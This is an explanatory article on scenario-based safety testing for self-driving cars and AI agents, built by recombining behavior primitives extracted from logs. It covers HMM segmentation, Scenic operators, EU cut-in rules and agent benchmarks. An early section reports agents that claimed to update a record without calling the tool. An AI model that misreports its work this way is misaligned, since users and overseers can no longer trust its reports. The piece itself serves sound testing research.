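# Building safety tests by recombining behavior primitives mined from real interactions

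## Why testers recombine recorded behavior

Scenario-based testing examines the safety of a system that acts among other people and machines, such as a self-driving car or an AI agent that makes payments for its user. The tester creates a scenario, which consists of a starting situation and the other participants' behavior over time, then runs the system under test (the car or agent) in it and checks whether the system stayed safe. Testers need many scenarios, and one way to get them is to cut records of real interactions into short pieces of behavior and join those pieces in new combinations.

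The method is older and more developed in driving. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes scenario-based testing as widely adopted there and typically run in simulation, though developers also test on closed tracks and public roads. Simulators dominate largely because real-world testing is expensive, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), and the usual aim is to find scenarios that make the system fail, for example by hitting an obstacle.

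Regulators now build on the same idea. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines a scenario as "a sequence or combination of situations" used to assess safety requirements. Manufacturers must show that their systems add no risk compared with manual driving, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved a global regulation requiring manufacturers to validate their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

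Testers began using this method on AI agents later than on ordinary software, because an agent's final answer can look fine even when its conduct was not. Ordinary software has no close parallel to this problem. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) ran agents through long adversarial conversations and found that some claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool that does so. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software used in the study, so the case for that product deserves some caution. The failure itself is easy to check, since the recorded trace shows whether the agent called the tool.

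### The parts of a test

Any software test has an input, a system under test, an output and an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the oracle with a function that identifies leap years. The function returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

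In scenario-based testing, the scenario is the input. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows an international standard in using "test case" only for a scenario together with its pass/fail criteria. The oracle applies those criteria, and in a safety test it must evaluate a whole stretch of behavior instead of a single returned value.

Testers recombine behavior taken from logs, which are records of real interactions. A driving log records the positions and speeds of the vehicle and the road users around it over time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides an AI agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. During execution, the agent's model produces text that triggers a tool call, such as a web search or a file edit, and the model uses the result in its next step. This loop can run for a few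 calls or for thousands.

### Two examples

A car under test follows another car along a city street. The lead car brakes, a second car cuts in from the next lane, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Suppose the developer's log contains each of these events many times, on different days and streets, but never all three within the same few seconds.

Driving engineers call that description a functional scenario, meaning one stated in ordinary words. Adding ranges for the speeds, gaps and timings turns it into a logical scenario, and choosing one value from every range gives a concrete scenario. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that testers can run only concrete scenarios, and that a single logical scenario with continuous ranges yields infinitely many of them.

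For each event taken alone, the European Commission supplies a usable oracle. The car must not hit a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, provided that no other vehicle has cut in. At speeds up to 60 km/h it must not hit an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. The rule for the cut-in depends on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed. The car must avoid the crash if, once the intruder is more than 30 cm into the lane, this time is at least

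v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the intruder, β is the car's hardest braking (6 m/s² for a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted), ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. The first term is the time that braking itself uses up, and the other two allow for the brakes' late start and gradual build-up. At a closing speed of 30 km/h the threshold comes to 0.94 seconds. The rule applies only if the intruder was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

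When all three events happen at once, the regulation gives the tester less guidance. The rule about the braking lead car no longer applies, because a vehicle has cut in, but the pedestrian rule still applies whatever maneuver the car is making. Beyond its listed cases, the regulation requires manufacturers to generate scenarios that cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and to document how they generated them.

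The second example concerns an AI agent that can search a user's contacts and send money. The user asks it to pay a contractor, but the search returns two people with that name, and the account number on file for the right one is out of date. Earlier in the conversation, the user had grown tired of being interrupted and told the agent to stop asking for confirmation.

Each of these facts is manageable alone. If two names match but confirmation is still on, the user sees the recipient before any money moves. If the user has waived confirmation but there is only one match, with a current account number, the payment goes through. When all three facts occur together, the agent can pay the wrong person, or the right person's old account, without anyone checking the details first.

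The oracle is harder to write for an agent than for the car. The agent behaves acceptably if it asks which contractor the user meant, or if it finds the answer and the new account number on a recent invoice. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can have several acceptable outcomes. A check has to accept all of them and still catch real failures.

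Testers commonly split the checking between code and a language model. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), fixed checks cover whatever a program can verify directly, such as the values the agent passed to a tool or a change in a stored record. A language model judges the cases that need interpretation. An action counts as a violation only if the agent carried it out, not if the agent merely proposed it or a safeguard blocked it. For the payment, a program can compare the account number in the transfer with the contractor's current one. The judge has to decide whether "stop asking me to confirm" also meant "choose between two people for me", and judges can be inconsistent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists erratic judges and brittle matching rules among the reasons clear-cut behavior can get a misleading score.

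### Where scenarios come from

Experts write many safety tests. For example, a safety engineer might work through the hazards of a road junction, or a security specialist might write a conversation in which a user tries to talk an agent into something harmful. In the agent benchmarks that *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) surveys, human experts define the risk categories and scenarios in advance, and each task has hard-coded rules for detecting violations. Experts can test for a danger that has never occurred, but they can also overlook dangers, and the users and drivers they invent may not behave as real people do.

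In replay, by contrast, the tester runs the system under test on a whole recorded interaction. AI developers do this too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay a representative sample of real conversations up to a user's message, then have a new model write the next reply. They contrast this sample with the industry's usual mix of synthetic, handwritten and deliberately difficult prompts. The recorded people are real, so testers don't have to question whether their behavior is realistic. However, replay covers only what has already happened, and only if it happened often enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a test on one million would probably miss.

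The third source is computer generation. A search algorithm can vary speeds and distances in a simulator until the car under test crashes, or a generative model trained on traffic data can produce new traffic. This gives the tester many scenarios and some control over their difficulty, but again they may not be realistic. Song and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of generative AI in driving tests and list poor generalization to under-represented data, which includes rare events almost by definition, as a common problem.

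Recombination belongs to this third family but takes its material from the log. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) classes it as data-driven generation, in which an algorithm recombines small blocks extracted from real driving. The paper distinguishes generation from scenario exploration, where a tester searches the parameter ranges of one logical scenario. For example, changing the closing speed of a cut-in from 20 to 30 km/h is exploration, while adding a pedestrian from another recording is recombination because it changes which events occur together.

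A behavior primitive is a short, reusable segment of behavior that a tester extracts from a log. Some of the driving literature calls it a traffic primitive. Recombining primitives gives testers many more situations than replaying the log does. If a log contains 50 instances of a lead car braking, 40 cut-ins and 30 pedestrians stepping into the road, replay offers 120 tests. Choosing one instance of each kind gives 60,000 combinations, before anyone varies the timing, and most of them are situations that the log doesn't contain. Unlike the pieces of an invented test, every primitive comes from something a real person did, such as a driver cutting in at a particular angle and speed or a user waiving confirmation in particular words.

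In its rules, the European Commission tells manufacturers to support the assumptions in their scenarios with evidence such as data collection campaigns and studies of real accidents. It also says that the values describing critical scenarios should not be limited to those already observed in databases. Recombining recorded behavior looks like a natural way to meet both demands.

### The argument in steps

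A developer relies on seven premises when they recombine logged behavior, run the resulting tests and take a good score as evidence of safety. The first three are about a single scenario and how the tester made it.

1. Behavior divides into reusable pieces. A cut-in, or a user's waiver of confirmation, remains the same behavior after the tester lifts it out of the log in which it occurred.
2. Testers can join the pieces. The cut-in from one street fits the positions and speeds of the cars on another, and the waiver fits a conversation about a different payment.
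3. The results are valid. The new scenario could happen, the participants in it behave plausibly, and the system under test has some safe response open to it.

The other four concern the whole suite, meaning the full set of scenarios that the developer runs.

4. The failures that matter need only a few factors at once. A factor is one aspect of a scenario that can take several values, such as the weather or the type of request. Ten factors with four values each give 1,048,576 combinations. If two or three factors are enough to trigger any important failure, the tester can get by with a covering array, a compact set of tests in which every combination of values of any two or three factors appears at least once.
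5. The coverage measure tracks hazards. As the measured share of combinations in the suite rises, so does the share of dangerous situations that the system has faced.
6. The log contains the pieces that matter. Joining can bring a recorded braking car and a recorded pedestrian together, but it cannot supply a kind of behavior that nobody recorded.
7. Test results predict results in use. A system that does well on the suite also does well on the road or with its users, and one that does badly on the suite does badly there.

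The conclusion is that a system which passes the suite will rarely fail dangerously in use. Either group of premises can hold when the other fails. One invalid scenario does limited damage, since a tester who notices it can discard it and keep the rest. But a suite made up entirely of valid scenarios can still include no pedestrians.

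## What a behavior primitive is and how it is extracted from logs

The argument for recombination first assumes that behavior divides into reusable pieces. Testing this assumption requires a definition of a piece that a program can apply to a log.

In driving research, a log is a series of samples taken at regular intervals, and a primitive is a run of consecutive samples with the same label. A primitive ends where the label changes, so primitives from the same log never overlap. Each label stands for a kind of behavior, and one kind usually has many instances. Authors often use "primitive" for both the kind and the instance, so "4,000 primitives" in one sentence and "20 primitives" in the next may describe the same data.

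A maneuver label is the name a person gives to what a driver did, and one labeled maneuver can contain several primitives. In *A Tempt to Unify Heterogeneous Driving Databases using Traffic Primitives*, Zhu, Wang and Zhao (2018) recorded a 34-second trip around a test site. The trip had five maneuvers, the last of them a right turn. Their algorithm, which used only steering and speed, divided the trip into eight primitives. Four of these were in the right turn, because the signals went through four distinguishable phases.

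A primitive is usually one part of a scenario, but it is more than a parameter value. In a cut-in, the primitive is the whole movement, a few seconds of changing positions and speeds, and the closing speed is one of its parameters. Lowering that speed from 30 km/h to 20 km/h gives another instance of the same kind of primitive.

### Letting an algorithm find the pieces

Wang and Zhao (2017), in *Extracting Traffic Primitives Directly from Naturalistically Logged Data for Self-Driving Applications*, extract primitives without specifying their kinds or number in advance. Their data come from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which recorded ordinary drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on their daily trips for several months, with the recording equipment out of sight. Ten times a second, each car logged 17 numbers: its own speed and acceleration, and the distance, relative speed and sideways position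 in relation to the lane of up to five vehicles ahead. When there were fewer than five vehicles, the unused numbers stayed at zero.

The core of the method is a hidden Markov model, which treats every sample as the visible product of a state that nobody observes. Here the hidden state is the kind of primitive in progress. Two rules generate the data:

pₜ ~ π(pₜ₋₁)

oₜ ~ F(θ(pₜ))

The sign ~ means "a random draw from". The symbol pₜ is the kind in progress at sample t, and oₜ is the 17 numbers in that sample. π(pₜ₋₁) is a list of probabilities, one for each kind that could come next, and depends only on the kind in progress one sample earlier. F is a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions, and θ holds its parameters for each kind. Wang and Zhao set the mean of every Gaussian to zero, so the kinds differ only in how widely each signal spreads around zero and which signals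 vary together.

An ordinary hidden Markov model needs the number of kinds in advance. Wang and Zhao leave it open with a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which starts from an infinite list of possible kinds, only some of which ever turn up in a finite log. The process first gives each kind an overall weight β. Statisticians compare this step to breaking pieces off a stick of length 1:

βᵢ = vᵢ (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vᵢ₋₁), where vᵢ ~ Beta(1, γ)

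Each v is the fraction broken off the remaining stick, and averages 1/(1 + γ). If γ is 1, the first kind gets half of the total weight on average, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. If γ is 9, the first kind gets a tenth on average, and the weight spreads over many more kinds. So γ controls how many kinds are likely before any data come in.

The process is hierarchical because it uses the weights β again to generate, for each kind i, a list πᵢ of probabilities for what follows it. Each list is a random variation on β, and a further parameter, α, controls how closely the lists resemble β. Without the shared weights, each kind would have its own separate set of successors, and the algorithm could never recognize a behavior as the same when it followed two different ones.

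Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2009), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, found a defect in this model when they used it to work out who was speaking when in recordings of meetings. The fitted model tended to contain redundant states and to flip rapidly among them, because nothing in it favors staying put. They added a "sticky" parameter, κ, which puts extra weight on continuing in the current state. The expected probability of moving from kind i to kind j is then

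E[πᵢⱼ] = (αβⱼ + κδᵢⱼ) / (α + κ)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same kind and 0 if they differ. With κ at zero, the original model returns.

Wang and Zhao start by assuming that α is about 1 and κ is about 100. With those values, a kind with a weight of 0.1 has a 99.1% chance of continuing into the next sample and lasts about 11 seconds on average. With κ at zero, the chance is 10% and the kind lasts barely longer than one sample on average. The fitting procedure still adjusts κ to the log, so stickiness makes rapid switching less likely but still possible. When Fox and colleagues tested the sticky model on artificial data with rapid switching, it captured the switching as quickly as the original model, though with more variation between runs.

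Wang and Zhao fit the model with Gibbs sampling. The program starts from provisional labels, then alternates many times between redrawing the parameters given the labels and redrawing the labels given the parameters. At the end, every unbroken run of one label counts as a primitive, so the same procedure divides the log into segments and groups them by type.

### What came out of the Michigan data

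Wang and Zhao obtained 12 kinds of primitive from a 100-second extract. They could check some of the cuts between primitives, because a vehicle's recorded values jump away from zero when it enters the sensor's view and back to zero when it leaves. The algorithm found most of these jumps but missed a few, including ones at 31.6 and 70.6 seconds. Such misses matter to a tester because a cut-in shows up in this log as a vehicle suddenly appearing ahead. If the algorithm misses that jump, the cut-in becomes part of a longer primitive of some other kind, and a tester who searches for cut-ins won't find it.

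Wang and Zhao acknowledge that gradual changes in speed and distance have no correct cut to compare with. Their evidence for these cases is one worked example with 14 primitives.

Wang and Zhao also ran the method on a day of driving from each of ten vehicles and got between 15 and 31 kinds of primitive per vehicle. The vehicle with 31 kinds supplied about 32 minutes of data and the one with 15 about 37 minutes, so longer recordings don't explain the difference. The average primitive lasted 1.6 seconds in one vehicle's log and 5.2 seconds in another's. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in drivers and traffic. But Wang and Zhao don't match the kinds across vehicles, so their results don't show whether the 31 kinds include the 15. A tester who wants to join a primitive from one car's log to a primitive from another's would need a single set of kinds that covers both cars.

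The paper's stated goal is to generate an infinite number of new traffic scenarios from limited data in four steps: extract the primitives, group them into kinds, model how the kinds relate, and generate scenarios. Wang and Zhao carry out the first two. They acknowledge that their primitives are not fully interpretable and that they have not measured how distinct the kinds are. *Multi-Vehicle Interaction Scenarios Generation with Interpretable Traffic Primitives and Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) later used the points where one primitive ends and the next begins to generate new trajectories.

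A companion study, *Understanding V2V Driving Scenarios through Traffic Primitives* (Wang, Zhang and Zhao, 2018), applied the sticky model to 976 encounters from the same Michigan project. In each encounter, two cars were within 100 meters of each other for more than ten seconds. Every sample held the positions and speeds of both cars. The model cut the encounters into 4,126 primitives with a median length of five seconds. Most encounters contained several primitives, but 114 contained only one, so a primitive can span a whole recorded interaction.

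Wang, Zhang and Zhao then sorted the 4,126 pieces with a second method. They stretched or squeezed each piece to 50 samples and tabulated the distance between the first car at every moment and the second car at every moment. They made a similar table for speeds and divided each table by its largest entry. They fed the resulting 5,000 numbers for each piece into k-means, an algorithm that sorts items around k averages into k groups, where the user chooses k. They tried every k from 2 to 50 and settled on 20, beyond which extra groups improved the fit only slightly and mainly added computing time.

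They write in their abstract that "there exist 20 kinds", and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep that number in the peer-reviewed version. It's better to read 20 as a reasonable setting than as a discovery about traffic. Several groups make sense. In the most common one, with 11.2% of all primitives, two cars on separate branches approach a Y-junction. But two other groups show a pair of stationary cars, and one seems to exist mainly because the GPS positions drifted. A tester who drew equally from all 20 kinds would base one test in twenty on sensor noise.

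The sorting also discards information that a safety test needs. Scaling every primitive to the same length removes its duration, and dividing by the largest entry removes absolute distance. If two cars pass with 5 meters to spare and another two follow the same pattern at ten times the scale, their distance tables are identical. This does little harm when describing traffic, but in a test the gap and the timing decide whether there is a crash. The tester therefore has to return to the original samples and shouldn't treat the members of a kind as interchangeable.

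### Other ways to cut a driving log

Logs can instead be segmented with hand-written rules, such as the European Commission's 30 cm threshold for a cut-in. *Driving Style Analysis Using Primitive Driving Patterns With Bayesian Nonparametric Approaches* (Wang, Xi and Zhao, 2017) describes earlier work that used thresholds on distance and relative speed to split car-following into five patterns, from closing in rapidly to falling behind rapidly. Such rules are easy to audit and give each segment a name from the start, but they depend heavily on who writes them. Wang, Xi and Zhao report that different researchers have divided a lane change into two, three and five phases.

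A tester can instead supply a template, an example of the maneuver, and have a program search the logs for similar stretches. Preparing templates takes time, and the program finds only the kinds of maneuvers for which the tester thought to supply one.

Clustering groups samples or segments by similarity and needs no list of maneuvers, but the analyst normally has to set the number of groups or the threshold for merging them. Wang, Xi and Zhao describe two clustering studies of car-following, one that used five patterns and one that used 30. Fox and colleagues report the same weakness in speech work, where methods that merge similar segments step by step are extremely sensitive to the merging threshold.

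A neural network can also learn primitives as tokens. It maps each short stretch of movement, often well under a second, to the nearest entry in a finite codebook. A trajectory then becomes a string of codebook entries, much as a sentence becomes a string of word pieces for a language model. The entries come from the data and need no names, but the designer usually chooses how many there are. A fraction of a second is also too short for a cut-in or for giving way at a junction, so the tester has to combine many tokens to produce recognizable behavior.

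### Why the number of kinds depends on the model

The Dirichlet process still involves an arbitrary choice, but it is made through the model's assumptions instead of by setting the number of kinds directly. Wang, Xi and Zhao ran three versions of the method on the same car-following data from 18 drivers. One had no κ, one was the sticky version, and one was a "semi-Markov" version that gives each kind an explicit distribution of durations. In one example event, they produced 9, 17 and 14 patterns, respectively. Over the whole data set, they produced 18,174, 26,373 and 24,591 segments.

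The researchers prefer the semi-Markov version, partly because it produces the fewest implausibly short segments. Only 0.65% of its segments lasted less than a second, compared with 2.2% and 4.4% for the other two (the paper's text and table disagree about which figure belongs to which). This reason is sensible, but it depends on an assumption about how long a segment of driving should last.

The mathematics points the same way. The simplest relative of these models is the Dirichlet process mixture, which sorts independent data points into clusters and ignores their order. After N points, the prior probability that the next one starts a new cluster is

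γ / (N + γ)

The probability that a new point starts a new cluster never reaches zero, so the expected number of clusters keeps growing with the size of the log. Under the prior alone, 1,000 points form about 7.5 clusters on average if γ is 1 and about 27 if γ is 5.

*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that more data does not necessarily fix this. The paper considers a mixture model with γ fixed and data from a single bell curve, where the right answer is one cluster. As the data grow without limit, the probability that the model assigns to there being only one cluster goes to zero. The model gets the number of clusters wrong but still recovers the overall shape of the data, because extra clusters with tiny weights hardly affect the fit.

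Giving γ its own prior, so that the data inform it, is a partial remedy. Ascolani and Lijoi (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that the count then converges on the right number for a class of mixtures. Wang and Zhao put priors on γ, α and κ, but the theorem covers mixtures, not hidden Markov models, and it assumes that the data come from a definite number of sources. That assumption holds for the speakers in a meeting, whom someone can count by listening to the recording. Nobody can count the kinds of driving in Ann Arbor that way, and there may be no true number of them.

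The tester therefore partly decides how finely to divide behavior into kinds, and this choice affects every test built from them. Fifteen kinds form 105 pairs and 31 kinds form 465, so a suite that tests every pair can be small or fairly large. Coarse kinds can hide differences that matter, such as when gentle and hard braking both count as "following". Very fine kinds no longer correspond to anything a driver does. The sticky version in the car-following study produced some patterns that lasted only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds.

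A useful check on a kind of primitive would be to swap one instance for another in the same scenario and see whether the system under test still gets the same result. If the result often changes, the kind is too coarse for that test. None of these driving studies included this check. The researchers judged their primitives by how well the model predicted held-out data, how compact the groups were, or whether the cuts matched a video of the trip. Those checks are suitable for describing traffic, but they don't show whether the primitives are the right size for a safety test.

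### Pieces of an agent's log

An AI agent's log is already divided into segments. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, distinguish logging at the level of the whole run, the individual call to a model or tool, and the message between agents or systems. Calls and messages have clear beginnings and ends, so finding them doesn't require a hidden Markov model. Deciding which segments are of the same kind is harder because, as Wang, Sun and colleagues warn, a uniform structure does not guarantee a uniform meaning. For example, "Yes, do that one" can appear in many logs and authorize a different action in each.

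The user turn is the most natural unit because it preserves what a real person wrote. In the payment example, the user's request to stop asking for confirmation is one turn. However, many turns make sense only when read with the turns before them.

Tool calls are easier to compare, since each has a name and a set of arguments. But the old agent made the recorded calls, and the new agent under test will make its own. A tester can reuse the environment's replies, such as contact search results that list two people with the same name. This works only if the new agent runs a search that would plausibly return those results.

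A failure mechanism is a more abstract unit. It is the reason something went wrong, separate from the particular words and tools involved. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a language model to extract such "pitfalls" from each run and name the root cause. Under its instructions, a loop of identical tool calls counts as one pitfall, and the model marks a recurring error with the same cause as repeated instead of listing it again.

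One of their results shows why this helps. Kimi K2.6, the model in last place, produced malformed tool arguments in 20 of the 21 reviews that the summary covers, and 17 reviews described the same wrapping mistake. Podivilov and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to a parser at the service that hosted the model. Grouping the failed tool calls by mechanism reduces a long list to one failure, with its main cause outside the model.

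Mechanisms should also transfer best between settings, since "acts on an outdated record after the user has waived checks" could apply to payments, prescriptions or deliveries. However, someone has to infer the mechanism, and a library of failure mechanisms covers only failures that someone has already noticed.

### How testers mine agent logs so far

AgentLens takes some of its scenarios from production use. Podivilov and colleagues, most of whom work at Explyt, which sells a coding assistant, started from the conversations of users who had consented to anonymous data collection. They reduced each conversation to an anonymized summary and worked only with the summaries after that. They extracted tags for the programming language, technology, type of task and application domain, then ran k-means on the tags. They inspected large clusters that the benchmark did not yet represent, such as users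 moving old database logic into Java code. For each such cluster, a programmer picked a matching open-source project, had the coding assistant generate a candidate scenario, and revised it to make it realistic, anonymous and checkable.

Other scenarios come from interviews in which programmers described work they had done that day or the day before. The released set has 16 scenarios. Each agent runs every scenario twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a mildly frustrated, occasionally impolite one, for a total of 32 runs.

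The benchmark keeps only the type of work from the production log. Summarizing removes the users' wording, their corrections and the order in which they changed their minds, and a language model with an assigned temperament plays the user instead. This protects privacy and probably keeps the benchmark closer to what programmers actually do. But it doesn't extract primitives, because the test contains no recorded behavior. The focus on large clusters also favors common work over the unusual requests that might interest a safety tester more.

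Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, stay closer to the recording. Each test in PhoneSafety, their benchmark for agents that operate a smartphone, is a safety-critical moment, a point where the agent's next action can decide whether the interaction stays safe. In one case, the user has asked for a song, and the screen shows a subscription page that requires payment first. The agent receives the user's instruction, the recent history, the current screen and a rule about what it may do without asking.

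The 700 cases come from 4,512 recorded trajectories, which contain about 75,000 steps in more than 130 Chinese apps. The trajectories show human annotators carrying out tasks the researchers designed, some of them adversarial, on real Android devices, not people's everyday phone use. In the main round of mining, the team screened 14,684 steps and flagged 885 candidates. Reviewers recorded judgments on 477 of these and accepted 384. A further round added scarce types of cases, such as deceptive pop-ups and unnecessary permission requests. The combined pool held 736 validated cases, from which the team picked 700 for breadth. The screens are real, but the mix of cases reflects the researchers' choices, so it doesn't show how often such moments arise in ordinary use.

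Isolating the moment makes it possible to distinguish an agent that avoids harm by choosing well from one that avoids it by doing nothing relevant. AutoGLM 9B, one of eight agents in the study, took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of the 684 cases that a program could score, but it took the safe action in 19.0% and did neither in the remaining 71.5%. A test that recorded only whether harm occurred would have made it look like one of the safest agents. Across the eight agents, general skill at phone tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.24 with choosing the safe action once the agent did something relevant.

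Tang and colleagues also measured, in effect, how much context a primitive needs to remain the same primitive. On a subset of about 200 cases, five models failed to do anything relevant 35.3% of the time on average. The figure rose to 40.6% without the history of earlier actions and to 77.0% without the screenshot.

The permission rule also affects which action counts as safe. The team rescored the same answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro under a looser rule, which lets the agent go ahead when the user's instruction already gives enough authority. The share scored as safe fell from 62.5% to 36.0%, and the unsafe share rose from 7.5% to 34.0%. A tester who extracts such a moment from a log without its permission rule therefore changes what the test measures.

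PhoneSafety's moments are closer to starting situations than to primitives, since each one stops before anything further happens. AgentLens keeps the subject of an interaction, but neither it nor PhoneSafety extracts a stretch of user behavior and reuses it in a different conversation. The first premise therefore has much less direct evidence for agents than for driving.

### When two drivers negotiate

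Suppose two drivers reach an unmarked junction at about the same time. The first slows down, the second edges forward, the first stops, and the second goes. Each driver is responding to the other's last move, so it is hard to say whose behavior the primitive records.

In Wang, Zhang and Zhao's encounter study, a primitive describes the behavior of a pair of cars, because every sample includes both. In one example, at a junction with traffic lights, a car brakes to a stop while another waits, then both stand still, then the second car turns left. The algorithm cut this into three primitives, and none of them fully describes what happened if one car is left out.

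A tester could still extract the first driver's trajectory from the negotiation and use it alone, but the car would then slow and stop for no visible reason. If the tester puts it next to a faster opponent, it still brakes at the recorded moment, whether or not that makes sense. The speeds are real, but the driver was yielding, which requires another driver to yield to. In this case, the first premise fails when the unit is a single driver.

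It works better for the pair, because a tester can replay the whole negotiation in front of the system under test, which approaches the junction as a third vehicle. The two recorded drivers still respond to each other, and the negotiation can be moved to any junction where the layout fits. This works at least until the third vehicle comes close enough that real drivers would have reacted to it.

A primitive is harder to use when the system under test takes the first driver's place. Only the second driver's recorded behavior remains, and it was a response to a human who is no longer there. If the system slows later than that human did, the recorded second driver edges forward anyway. The tester needs to know how the second driver would respond to each thing the other car might do, but a single recording contains only one response to one course of events. The tester has to estimate the rest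 from many other negotiations, and the result is a model of how drivers behave rather than a piece of the log.

Conversations raise the same problem. In the payment example, the user waived confirmation after the agent repeatedly interrupted. The waiver would be odd if the agent under test had asked nothing, and the log doesn't show what this user would have written to an agent that interrupted less.

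## How primitives are joined into a new scenario

The second premise is that testers can build a new scenario from the primitives they have cut from a log. They do this mostly with five operations.

- Sequence runs one primitive after another, as when a car brakes and then changes lanes.
- Parallel composition runs several at once, such as a cut-in while a pedestrian steps off the kerb.
- Relocation moves a primitive to another place, for example to a junction with different angles.
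- Variation changes a primitive's parameters, such as the speed of a cut-in.
- Model sampling replaces the recorded pieces with a statistical model fitted to the log, from which the tester draws new behavior.

Most tests need more than one of these operations. To put a pedestrian from one street in front of a car from another, the tester has to relocate at least one of them, run both in parallel and adjust the timing so that they meet.

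### Scenic's operators

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios, which Fremont (2020), in *Scenic*, presents along with its uses in driving and robotics. A tester writes small scenarios as modules and combines them into larger ones. The language's documentation, Scenic's *Composing Scenarios*, defines four ways to do this:

- In a sequence, one scenario begins after another ends. The tester writes `do A` on one line and `do B` on the next.
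- In parallel composition, both run at the same time. The tester writes `do A, B`.
- `do choose A, B, C` runs exactly one of the three, picked at random.
- `do shuffle A, B, C` runs all three, one after another, in random order.

Each module can have preconditions. A car can run a red light only at an intersection, and a car can park on the shoulder only if the road has one. The choice operator picks only among scenarios whose preconditions hold at that moment, so the mix of events in the finished suite depends on the map as well as on the weights the tester assigns. Suppose a red-light runner has a weight of 2, and a jaywalker and a parked car have a weight of 1 each. The red-light runner is chosen with probability 1/2 where all three are possible, but 2/3 where only the parked car is ruled out because the road has no shoulder. If no scenario is possible, Scenic discards the simulation and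 tries again.

A behavior can also become impossible after it has started. In Fremont's example, a car following a lane swerves onto the shoulder to avoid an accident, then tries to resume lane following when it is no longer in a lane. To catch this, the tester can attach an invariant, a condition that Scenic checks at every time step. When the condition fails, Scenic rejects the run unless the tester has supplied a recovery behavior, such as getting back onto the road.

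Scenic's `mutate` command adds random noise to an object's position and heading. Fremont suggests using it on a scene taken from real-world data to produce many similar scenes quickly. Scenic still enforces its usual requirements, so the noise cannot push one car into another.

OpenSCENARIO, a scenario language from the industry standards body ASAM, also lets testers compose behaviors serially or in parallel. These operators arrange behaviors but don't determine where they come from. A Scenic module is a short hand-written program, and it represents recorded behavior only if the tester fits it to a log.

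When primitives are joined in sequence, the end of one must also match the start of the next. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) define a primitive scenario as running from a set of initial states to a set of terminal states. Their primitives are stretches of road, such as a straight segment or a roundabout, and they use tests on these parts to estimate failure rates on a long route. The estimate works only if the states in which cars leave one part overlap with the states in which they enter the next, so the researchers start each part at a range of speeds and headings to make overlap more likely. A tester who joins two recordings has less freedom, because each recording has only one starting state and one final state.

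### A braking car that cuts in

Suppose a recorded car brakes from 20 m/s to 10 m/s, and the tester wants it to cut in front of the car under test immediately afterwards. The cut-in comes from a recording of a different driver, who changed lanes at a steady 15 m/s. If the tester plays the two recordings back to back, the car gains 5 m/s between one sample and the next. At ten samples a second, that is an acceleration of 50 m/s², about five times gravity, which no ordinary car can manage.

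The original cut-in was mild. Suppose the car under test is traveling at a steady 72 km/h, and the other car starts 20 meters ahead in the next lane and is 30 cm over the line after one second. By then the gap is 15 meters and the time to collision is 3 seconds. The European Commission's cut-in rule requires the car under test to avoid a crash at this closing speed if the time to collision is at least 0.67 seconds, so this is an easy test.

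The tester can remove the jump in speed by slowing the cut-in down or inserting acceleration before it. The table shows how each repair changes the test.

| Version of the cut-in | Closing speed | Gap at the 30 cm mark | Time to collision | Threshold in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 5 m/s | 15 m | 3.0 s | 0.67 s |
| Forward speed lowered to 10 m/s, sideways movement unchanged | 10 m/s | 10 m | 1.0 s | 1.08 s |
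| Whole recording played at two-thirds speed | 10 m/s | 5 m | 0.5 s | 1.08 s |
| 2.5 seconds of acceleration inserted first | 5 m/s | 15 m | 3.0 s | 0.67 s |

Both slower versions fall below the threshold, so the rule no longer requires the car under test to avoid the crash. The tester has therefore combined two ordinary pieces of driving into a test that a car can fail without breaking the rule.

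Starting the other car further ahead only partly helps. With the forward speed lowered, a start 25 meters ahead restores the recorded gap of 15 meters but leaves only 1.5 seconds to collision. A start 40 meters ahead restores the recorded 3 seconds to collision but doubles the gap to 30 meters. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so once the closing speed changes, the tester can preserve either the gap or the time to collision, but not both.

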